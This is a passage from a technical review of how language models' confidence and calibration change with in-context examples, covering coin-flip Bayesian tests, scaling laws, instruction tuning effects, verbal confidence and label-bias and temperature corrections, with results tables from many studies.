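The tests covered three artificial problems: coin flips with 30%, 50% or 70% heads, numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1, and short descriptions of patients that gave whether each had a symptom and whether each had a disease. In the patient data, 70% of patients with the symptom had the disease, as did 30% of patients without the symptom. The models, all since superseded, were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. The prompt described the type of distribution and stated that the observations were independent.

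The property mostly held for coin flips over short stretches. With 50 observed flips and 25 invented ones, most models stayed within the reference ranges. The main exception was GPT-4, on the coins with a 30% and a 50% chance of heads. Violations became more frequent with 100 invented flips. When the bell curve had a mean of −1 and the models saw 100 observations and invented 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions.

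GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on the coins than the large GPT-3 model. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible, but the models differ in many other ways.

Failures over long sequences are weaker evidence against a model than failures over short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip it generates, it goes wrong at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and in 63% of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on short sequences and removing outliers.

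### How fast uncertainty should shrink

Falck and colleagues also measured how much the generated sequences differed from one another. They estimated the rate of heads from each sequence and took the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. A learner that is uncertain about the coin's rate generates some sequences with many heads and some with few, so a wide range indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

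The calibration argument for the next flip also applies to the rate. If the data come from a Bayesian learner's prior, the average squared spread of its beliefs about the rate equals the average squared error of its estimate. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/k$, so four times as many flips should halve the spread.

On a fair coin, the spread of sequences from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips, because its sequences varied less than so little evidence justified. Mistral and the large GPT-3 model were closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it exactly. An error like GPT-3.5's would make a model overconfident after a handful of examples, but this test establishes it only for one model and one coin.

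The martingale property is a weak guide to calibration. A model that always gives heads a 50% chance passes both drift tests, even though it learns nothing from the flips. Another model might fail them and still be nearly calibrated on the next flip, which is all most users want. If its forecast drifts from 0.66 to 0.60 as it generates more flips, at least one of those forecasts is wrong, but the drift doesn't show which one.

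*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) distinguishes exactly Bayesian forecasts from nearly Bayesian ones. If shuffling the examples changes a model's forecast, the model cannot be exactly Bayesian on data whose order is irrelevant. Its forecasts may still be close enough to the Bayesian ones that its total log loss over a sequence is nearly as low. When Jayasekera and colleagues averaged over shuffled prompts, the mere presence of an extra question changed the model's predictions less, which suggests that averaging brings a model closer to Bayesian behaviour.

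### Repeated answers to real questions

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the drift test from coins to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. On a CommonsenseQA question, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

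The drift shrank when the prompt included a few "seed" answers that the model had given independently to the plain question. It also shrank when the model was fine-tuned to make its first forecasts match its later ones. Combining the two methods worked best.

Less drift did not reliably mean better calibration, as these ECE values for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| How the model answered | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
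|---|---|---|---|
| Once, directly | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeatedly | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeatedly, after five seed answers | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| After fine-tuning, with five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

On CommonsenseQA, seed answers made the model more coherent by reducing the drift. They also restored accuracy, which had dropped from 78% to 50% when the model answered repeatedly without them. But they made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but doesn't make a model calibrated.

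The smaller differences deserve little weight. All the accuracies on CommonsenseQA are whole percentages, which suggests that there were 100 test questions. With that many questions and ten bins, the noise floor at 78% accuracy would be about 0.10. The experiment also differs from ordinary in-context learning because the prompt filled up with the model's own answers to one question, which, unlike solved examples, carry no outside information.

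### Comparing forecasts with the exact answer

A more direct test than checking for drift is to show a model real coin flips and compare its forecast with the Bayesian one. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran this test on small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2.

With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias made little difference to a base model, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the stated rate. Including actual flips helped much more. Three flips brought the forecast considerably closer to the coin's true rate, but a gap remained even after 100.

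A model that prefers heads has the wrong prior for real coins, but it may still be calibrated on its training text, because people who write "I flipped a coin and it landed on" may well continue with "heads" more than half the time.

To study the updating, Gupta and colleagues switched the coin from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips. The forecasts didn't match a standard Bayesian update, which gives all flips equal weight, but they did match one that gives flips less weight as they get older. This update keeps running totals $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before counting each new flip, and forecasts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\gamma = 1$, older flips keep their full weight.

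The best-fitting factor $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Most instruction-tuned models had lower factors than their base versions, but Mistral's rose from 0.69 to 0.91. The total weight of past flips cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 8.4 flips for the base Llama model and 1.9 for the instruction-tuned one. A hundred examples would then give the model little more information than the last dozen or so.

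Such forgetting harms calibration even when the prior is perfect. On a steady coin with 70% heads, forecasts with a factor of 0.88 would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.12, however long the prompt. The standard deviation of the ideal learner's forecasts would fall to 0.045 after 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from bad priors rather than faulty updating, and *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) likewise attributes errors to misspecified models. Yet a factor of 0.47 is a serious fault if the coin is steady. Part of the forgetting may be a sensible response to a coin that changed halfway through, so the fitted factors could overstate how much models forget when the coin is steady.

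In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used a coin whose probability of heads stayed fixed. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, showing each one 100 flips one at a time, along with running totals of heads and tails. After each flip, the model predicted the next one by choosing a letter that stood for heads or tails. The researchers averaged over both assignments of letters to sides to cancel any preference for a letter.

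The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model that gives heads a 97% probability picks the more likely side but is overconfident by 22 percentage points.

The larger models may have been choosing the likelier outcome rather than reporting its probability. The prompt told them to predict the next flip and reply with only A or B. If a coin mostly lands heads, the best strategy is to choose heads every time, so even a model that has estimated the coin's rate correctly has reason to put a probability near 1 on the letter for heads. A user who takes that probability as the chance of being right will still be misled.

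How the flips were divided into messages also affected the forecasts. The smallest Qwen model's forecasts were on average 26.4 points from the Bayesian forecast with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message. The flips and totals were the same in each case, so an ideal learner's forecasts would not have changed.

### A Bayesian law for the learning curve

The best-known positive case for Bayesian updating concerns which task a prompt is about, not the rate of a coin. During training, the argument goes, a model learns many tasks, and the examples in a prompt tell it which of them applies. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the probability that a model gives the correct next example after $k$ examples:

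$$p(k) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kk+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kk+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kk}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kk}\rho^-}$$

$P^+$ is the probability of a correct example under the right task, and $P^-$ is its probability under the other tasks. $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the right task and the other tasks. $K$ measures how much each example counts. With $K = 1$, each example multiplies the odds of the right task by $P^+/P^-$.

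Suppose the right task has a prior probability of 0.1, and correct examples have a probability of 0.8 under it and 0.2 otherwise. The formula then gives a correct answer a probability of 0.26 with no examples, 0.38 with one, 0.58 with two, 0.73 with three and 0.79 with five. The probability levels off at 0.8 rather than 1 because individual answers remain uncertain even when the task is certain.

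Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian law on small transformers they trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial sources. They compared it with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, none of which assumes Bayesian learning. All four fit whole learning curves about equally well, with typical errors of 2.7–2.8% of the average probability. The Bayesian law extrapolated best. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 4.9% on the rest, compared with 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law.

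The fitted parameters also made sense. The priors were roughly equal, matching the five sources' equal shares of the training data, and $K$ generally rose when examples were longer and therefore more informative.

The advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to seven real instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on a mix of datasets that included two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks. The average errors were 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.8% for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but that their results don't prove it.

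The formula also can't describe every learning curve. With a positive $K$, the probability of the correct example can only rise or stay level, but the researchers saw many models get worse near the end of the context window. They left out the last 10% of the window.

Even a good fit would not establish calibration, because the law describes the probability of correct answers, not how often the model's confident answers are right. But $K$ can help explain overconfidence. In the example above, a model with the proper $K$ of 1 would assign the right task a probability of 31% after one example. A model with a $K$ of 2 would count the example twice and assign it 64%. After ten examples both would be almost certain, so the excess confidence would appear early and then fade. That would fit a calibration error that rises with the first example and later falls. But fitted values of $K$ can't confirm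 this explanation, because a high $K$ may only mean that the examples are long and informative.

### Transformers trained to report their uncertainty

Researchers can know the prior of a transformer trained only on artificial tasks, but not that of a general language model, which learns from text of every kind. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), transformers trained on artificial tasks can approximate Bayesian inference, while studies of general language models have found that these models weigh evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt.

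Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers to give both a prediction and its uncertainty. Each prompt contained up to 100 points from a new linear function with random noise. For every point, the model output a mean $\hat y$ and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, and training lowered this loss:

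$$\log \hat\sigma + \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}$$

The average loss is lowest when the predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error, which includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the expected squared error is 4, predicting $\hat\sigma = 2$ gives an average loss of 1.19. Predicting $\hat\sigma = 1$ raises the loss to 2.00, because the errors are then much larger than predicted, and predicting $\hat\sigma = 4$ raises it to 1.51.

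On new tasks of the kind used in training, the transformers came close to the best achievable predictor for both outputs. Liu and colleagues then changed the average noise level from about 1 in training to about 0.5, 2 or 4 in the test tasks. A true Bayesian learner with the old prior starts with the wrong estimate of the noise level but corrects it as it sees more examples. The transformers deviated from this behavior, especially when the noise was far from the training level. They did better after training on 65,536 different tasks than on 4,096.

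Near-perfect uncertainty estimates on familiar tasks are therefore not evidence that a model is doing Bayesian inference, because it may have learned shortcuts that only work for those tasks. If language models behave the same way, their confidence should be most trustworthy for the kinds of prompts that were common in training. The theory that models become calibrated through training on text also implies this.

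Uncertainty estimates can also get worse when prompts are longer than those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained some models on prompts of at most 44 examples and tested them on up to 100. With the standard positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the prompt, the estimates became much worse beyond 44 examples. Without it, they stayed close to optimal. Randomly shifting the positions during training also helped, because the models were then trained on the later positions, though never on so many examples at once.

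Models did worse on the reverse test. Those trained only on prompts of 45 or more examples gave poor uncertainty estimates when given fewer than 20, even without positional encoding. Similarly, a language model that is well calibrated with eight examples might be poorly calibrated with 800. These experiments show that such a failure is possible, but not how large the risk is for language models, which train on texts of many lengths.

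### Intervals with a guarantee

Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, used conformal prediction instead of relying on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives a range that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

The method tries many candidate values for the unknown answer. With 19 examples, it adds the new point with each candidate in turn as its answer, makes predictions for all 20 points, and ranks the errors. It keeps the candidate unless the new point's error is among the two largest. If all 20 points come from the same source and the procedure treats them alike, the true value has an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being kept. A bad model makes the range of kept values wide but doesn't change that guarantee.

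Computing these intervals normally requires fitting a new regression for every candidate. Huang and colleagues instead used a simplified transformer that learns from the examples in its prompt and predicts all the points in one pass. They compared its intervals with exact ones from ridge regression, the standard method that such a transformer should imitate on noisy linear data. They found that the transformer's uncertainty estimates were robust and required little computation.

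This guarantee differs from calibrated confidence. It covers the average over many new points, not each one, and the method outputs a range instead of a probability for one answer. It also requires a procedure that doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which a language model doesn't automatically satisfy if shuffling its prompt changes its predictions.

### From coins to language

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on small labelled datasets with a known correct probability for the next case. It argues that models that reason badly on such clear problems should be used with caution on more complex ones. Doing well on the clear problems doesn't show that a model will do well on complex ones, because a model that gives perfect probabilities for coin flips may still be poorly calibrated on medical questions.

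Even failures on coin flips may not fully carry over to language tasks, because the examples serve a different purpose. Estimating a coin's rate requires counting flips, so a model that uses only the last eight can never be precise. In a sentiment prompt, the model has already learned to distinguish praise from complaint, and the examples mostly serve to identify the task and the labels to use. In the earlier illustration of the Bayesian law, five examples raised the odds of the right task from 9 to 1 against to more than 100 to 1 in favour, so a model that used only the last eight would lose almost nothing.

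The coin results are most relevant to properties of a language task for which counting matters, such as how common each label is or how often labellers disagree. They fit the earlier finding that the largest Anthropic model chose "none of the above" too rarely even with twenty examples, although poor counting is only one possible cause.

Most language tasks also can't be compared with an exact answer, because there is no agreed prior over the tasks a sentiment prompt might represent. Reasonable priors would give different ideal confidences after two examples but nearly the same one after two hundred, so the mismatch at large *k* is easier to attribute to the model. On the steady coins, an unlucky choice of prior can't explain the gap that remained after 100 flips, because with a uniform prior and 90% heads, the ideal learner would be less than one percentage point short.

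## Experiments that change the examples, the model's training or the form of the answer

Adding examples makes a prompt longer and also gives the model new cases and often new labels. Raising *k* alone can't separate these effects, so some researchers have repeated the same examples or chosen them differently. Others have changed the model, had it explain its answer first, or asked it to put its confidence into words.

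### Repeated examples

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone improves calibration. They had LLaMA-7B label film reviews from SST-2 using three kinds of prompt, which contained distinct examples, copies of one review and its label, or copies of one review's text followed by a single label.

| Prompt | ECE, *k* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, *k* = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
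| Distinct examples | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.740 | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| Copies of review and label | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 |
| Copies of review, one label | 0.098 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 |

Eight distinct examples lowered the calibration error, but eight copies of one example left it slightly higher than a single copy did, so a longer prompt is not enough by itself to lower the error. The copies did raise accuracy by eight points, perhaps because they made the format clearer.

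The test doesn't prove that the new reviews caused the improvement. Eight copies of one example show only one of the two labels, whereas eight random examples show both in more than 99% of draws if the labels are equally common. Four copies each of a positive and a negative review would have been a better control. The prompts that label only one review have another problem, because they show the model several unlabeled reviews in a row, which is the wrong pattern to learn.

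The ECE with one example is also uncertain, because the paper's main results put it at 0.142 for this model on SST-2, not 0.098. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error in these controlled prompts still rises before it falls. If it started at 0.142, however, adding distinct examples would have lowered it at every step.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B on AG News and the five-object puzzles, repeating sets of four or ten examples. Missing labels are less of a problem in this test, since ten random news articles cover all four topics about 78% of the time if the topics are equally common. Only distinct examples lowered what the researchers call epistemic uncertainty, the average entropy of predictions from single prompts.

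This result is encouraging for calibration, although the study didn't measure it. Copies contain no new information, so if they had the same effect as new examples, the model would become more confident without becoming more accurate. This doesn't seem to have happened with Llama on these two tasks.

### Random or similar examples

Dhar and colleagues compared random examples with examples similar to the test question. They used a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked the *k* training examples whose embeddings were closest to the question's. The table gives the uncorrected ECE in percent, first with random examples and then with similar ones.

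| Task (number of labels) | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reviews (2) | 15.3 → 17.1 | 14.2 → 18.9 | 4.9 → 4.3 | 7.8 → 9.3 |
| Toxic comments (2) | 19.9 → 15.9 | 15.2 → 14.8 | 10.4 → 10.4 | – |
| Whether to call a tool (3) | 36.4 → 33.1 | 25.6 → 17.9 | 14.2 → 7.2 | 17.7 → 11.0 |
| Medical questions (4) | 21.8 → 17.3 | 28.8 → 24.7 | 6.0 → 4.4 | 11.3 → 9.0 |
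| CommonsenseQA (5) | 21.8 → 18.3 | 20.7 → 19.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 | 11.9 → 11.4 |
| Harmful requests (15) | 46.5 → 24.9 | 25.3 → 25.1 | 16.3 → 18.4 | – |
| Which tool to use (47) | 23.0 → 9.4 | 20.0 → 11.6 | 12.8 → 7.6 | – |
| Voice-assistant requests (60) | 21.2 → 10.7 | 17.2 → 11.3 | 10.7 → 7.1 | – |
| Average | 25.7 → 18.3 | 20.9 → 18.0 | 10.2 → 8.3 | 12.2 → 10.2 |

For Phi-4-mini, more than three quarters of the total improvement in ECE came from the three tasks with the most labels, where its accuracy also rose by 23 to 29 points. On the other five tasks, its ECE fell by only 2.7 points on average.

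Examples similar to the input probably help because they often have the right label. With sixty equally common labels, fifteen random examples include the right label only 22% of the time. An overconfident model can become better calibrated by getting more answers right, without lowering its confidence, so much of the benefit may come from showing it the right label.

Similar examples made calibration worse for three of the four models on the counterfactual task. In this task, the model decides whether a product review describes something that didn't happen, as in "I wish it had come with a charger". Two reviews of chargers may have similar embeddings but different labels, because the label depends on the grammar rather than the product. Phi-4-mini's accuracy also fell, from 78.0% to 76.6%.

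On harmful requests, Qwen3.5's ECE rose by about two points, meaning its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. But its multi-class Brier score improved from 0.505 to 0.437, so the probabilities became more useful overall.

Similar examples can also reduce accuracy when they contain worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the examples most and least similar to each question. The most similar examples gave higher accuracy in sorting bank customers' requests. In geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they gave lower accuracy than either the least similar examples or the original, unsorted ones. The researchers suggest that problems can look alike but need different methods.

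### Instruction tuning and human feedback

Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training makes models more accurate but less well calibrated. This holds for their averages over different values of *k*, but the results vary a great deal between tasks. The table compares two base models with further-trained versions of them. Alpaca is an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B.

| Task and model | ECE, *k* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
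|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, LLaMA-7B | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| RTE, Alpaca | 0.175 | 0.270 | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| AG News, LLaMA-7B | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.158 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| AG News, Alpaca | 0.043 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| CB, Llama 2 7B | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.226 | 0.222 |
| CB, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.287 | 0.223 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.170 |

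The harm to calibration is clearest on RTE. With eight examples, Alpaca and LLaMA had similar accuracy (69.0% and 69.8%), but Alpaca's calibration error was three times as high as LLaMA's.

On AG News, the two models had nearly the same curve, with a peak at two examples. Both also became less accurate between one and two examples, so instruction tuning can't have caused the peak. On CB, the chat model started with more than twice the base model's error but had a lower one from two examples on. CB has only 56 questions, though, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

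Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The model's calibration looked very poor. They expected this because such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. But dividing the model's logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

This division doesn't change which answer has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy stays the same. The result suggests that the training exaggerated the differences between logits without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't repair.

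Even if the exaggeration is the same at every *k*, the calibration error can change as examples are added. Suppose a calibrated model has two possible answers and further training multiplies its logits by 2.5:

| Calibrated confidence | Confidence after training | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 73% | 13 points |
| 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| 80% | 97% | 17 points |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5 points |

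If examples raise this model's accuracy from 50% to 95%, its calibration error first rises and then falls, even though it uses every example correctly. If the model is already right 70% of the time without examples, its error starts near the peak and adding examples mostly lowers it. The chat version of Llama 2 followed the second pattern on AG News. It was 79% accurate without examples, and its calibration error fell as examples were added. The illustration is too simple to prove that exaggerated logits caused that fall.

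### Examples in the prompt or in the training data

Someone with a few hundred labelled examples can also fine-tune the model on them, changing its weights instead of its prompt. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on seven tasks with Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model from 2022.

The paper reports impossible ECE values for two tasks, SST-2 and RTE. Both values are above 0.8, but the model was about 95% accurate on SST-2 and 88% on RTE. With two labels whose probabilities add up to one, confidence is never below 0.5, so the ECE at these accuracies can't reach 0.6. This makes the paper's other values less trustworthy, since the same code presumably produced them.

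On the remaining five tasks, examples in the prompt had mixed effects. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, they lowered ECE from 0.231 to 0.129 on customer intents and from 0.318 to 0.271 on hate speech. They raised it from 0.142 to 0.183 on five-level film ratings and from 0.432 to 0.476 on political manifestos, and hardly changed it on ANLI, a harder task similar to RTE.

Fine-tuning had larger effects in both directions. It cut the error to 0.011 on customer intents and 0.201 on manifestos, but raised it to 0.403 on film ratings, even though the model became more accurate there. On hate speech, the error rose to 0.354 with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 0.193 when the researchers also put examples in the prompts during training and testing.

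Li and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether Flan-T5 had seen a task in its original training. Fine-tuning on a familiar task teaches the model little but makes it more certain. They recommend fine-tuning for unfamiliar tasks, and combining examples in the prompt with a correction for familiar tasks. With more training data, fine-tuning on film ratings improved both accuracy and calibration, so some of the harm may come from having too few training examples.

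### Writing an explanation first

A model that explains its reasoning before it answers can be very confident in a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a CommonsenseQA question about what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do. The correct option was "analyse". The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose "go somewhere" with a confidence of 0.50, the 13-billion-parameter model chose "hear news" with 0.87, and the 30-billion-parameter model chose "go somewhere" with 0.97.

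The way researchers read the confidence can cause this. The probability of the answer token depends on the explanation the model has just written. For a question $x$, an explanation $e$ and an answer $y$, the model's overall probability of the answer is an average over all the explanations it might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a model writes an explanation that favours A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, then assigns a probability of 0.98 to the answer it argued for. Its overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60, but its confidence in any single run is 0.98. If A is right on 60% of such questions, the overall probability is calibrated, but the confidence from a run that argues for A is about 38 points too high. Sampling many responses and counting the answers would give a figure close to 0.60.

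Kadavath and colleagues point out that models cannot distinguish text they wrote from text that someone else gave them. A model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence. More examples could strengthen this tendency, because the explanation in each one leads to the correct answer. That would fit LLaMA's high confidence in its wrong answers on the question-answering tasks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to explanations mainly by comparing different kinds of tasks. The question-answering tasks were also harder, which leaves more room for overconfidence. To measure how much of the overconfidence comes from explanations, researchers would need to run the same questions and examples without them.

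Chung, Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of ordinary instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, with up to 128 examples with worked solutions. The ordinary models' accuracy was unstable and often fell with more examples, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently.

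The reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, while the average length of its reasoning fell by 24%. When the researchers turned off its reasoning mode, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

These experiments didn't measure confidence, but the results show that a well-calibrated reasoning model should become more confident on these tasks as the number of examples grows, while a well-calibrated ordinary model should sometimes become less confident. A user can't apply one rule, such as trusting answers more when the prompt is longer, to both kinds of model.

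On reasoning tasks, accuracy also varied more between five random orders of the same examples as *k* grew, whereas in classification it varies less. Someone who uses a single long prompt of worked solutions should therefore check its calibration with the examples in the order they will be used.

### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and its earlier answer, and has it choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability below 10%) to "Almost certain" (above 90%). Other prompts call for a number from 0 to 100. Ten classes miss many small changes, since a model whose confidence rises from 92% to 95% would stay in the same class.

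In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. They also found that it did not simply reproduce the uncertainty in the model's logits. Adding examples may therefore affect stated confidence and token probabilities differently.

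This separation could be useful for models trained on human feedback, because that training can distort their token probabilities. According to *DirEAG* (2026), Tian and colleagues found that such models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues found that their stated confidence is still often too high.

The few tests of examples with stated confidence have been discouraging. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. One version wrote its prediction as a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. They hoped a few examples would greatly help this version on new kinds of question, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to reading the prediction from an added output.

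Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that models stated when given three examples and when given none. The examples made the Brier score worse on trivia questions and slightly better on school mathematics. This is evidence against assuming that examples always help, though two values of *k* are too few to show how calibration varies with the number of examples.

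Their main Brier score also differs from the usual one, because it compares confidence with the share of repeated attempts at a question that succeed, not with the outcome of a single attempt. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts and states a confidence of 70%, it gets a perfect score of 0. The usual score would average 0.21, because each single attempt is either right or wrong. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

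Examples for stated confidence are also harder to write than ordinary ones, because each needs a suitable confidence level as well as the correct answer. If every example gives 90%, the model may copy that number. One solution would be to have the model answer each example question many times and use the share of correct answers as the stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues produced their training data this way, with thirty attempts per question.

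The confidence a model states also depends on how the request for it is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the confidences that models stated under different prompt wordings, and found that larger models were more consistent. Experiments that vary the number of examples should therefore keep the request and its scale the same, especially with small models.

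## Correcting confidence with the examples already in the prompt

Papers on in-context learning use "calibration" for two goals. One is to remove a model's bias toward some labels so that it picks the right label more often. The other is to make confidence match accuracy, which is the sense used so far. A method can achieve the first goal without improving expected calibration error (ECE), and may even make it worse.

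### Removing a preference for some labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often or late in the prompt, and words that were common in the model's training text. When a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

An input with no content can show whether a model prefers one label. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave the text "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being "positive", while an unbiased model would give each label 50%. The correction divides each label's probability on a new input by its probability on "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result.

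Suppose the model gives "positive" 58% and "negative" 42% for a real review. The division gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, which become 46% and 54% when rescaled to add up to one. The answer therefore changes to "negative". Corrections of this kind raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues note that their goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy. Their formula also applies a softmax to the divided numbers. This doesn't change which label scores highest, but in this example it would cap the confidence in "positive" at 83%, however clear the review.

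Even without that cap, the correction can't fix general overconfidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer but right 80% of the time, and it gives each label a 50% probability when the input is "N/A". The model has no preference between the labels to remove, so the correction changes nothing and the model stays 15 points overconfident.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that many later methods of this type also just move the threshold at which the model switches labels. Besides moving the threshold, the paper's own method fits a multiplier for each label, and a negative multiplier reverses the model's judgement. With eight examples in the prompt, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on five-level film ratings from 24% to 44%, partly by reversing the model's choice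 between "negative" and "very negative". The paper's main measure is macro-F1, which scores only the chosen labels, not the model's confidence.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the correction to each prompt. The method calculates the surprise of each example's label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A small network, which needs labelled training data, takes these values in order and produces an adjustment for each label. On eight tasks with three examples per prompt, the method raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the same tests, the "N/A" correction lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.3 points and raised the larger one's by 0.8, far below the best gains on GPT-3.

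Dhar and colleagues directly tested how a 2024 label-bias method by Jang and colleagues affects ECE, using Phi-4-mini with random examples. The method predicts each example's label from the other examples, averages the predictions to estimate the model's label bias, and divides by that estimate. Average ECE rose from 25.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2%.

One possible reason is that such an average also reflects how common each label is. If 80% of comments are harmless, a model that favours "harmless" is partly right to do so, and removing that preference worsens its calibration. The result covers only one model, and ECE fell on two of the eight tasks.

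### Recalibration with extra labelled data

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by dividing all its logits by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers its confidence in every prediction, and one below 1 raises it.

Zhang and colleagues tried temperature scaling on the base model Llama 2 7B in three ways. They fitted one temperature without examples and used it for every *k*, fitted a separate temperature for each *k*, and fitted one for each prompt. They also tried scaling-binning, which fits a scaling function, sorts the predictions into ten groups of equal size, and replaces each confidence with its group's average.

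The table gives ECE averaged over prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results, because several of its printed averages don't match them.

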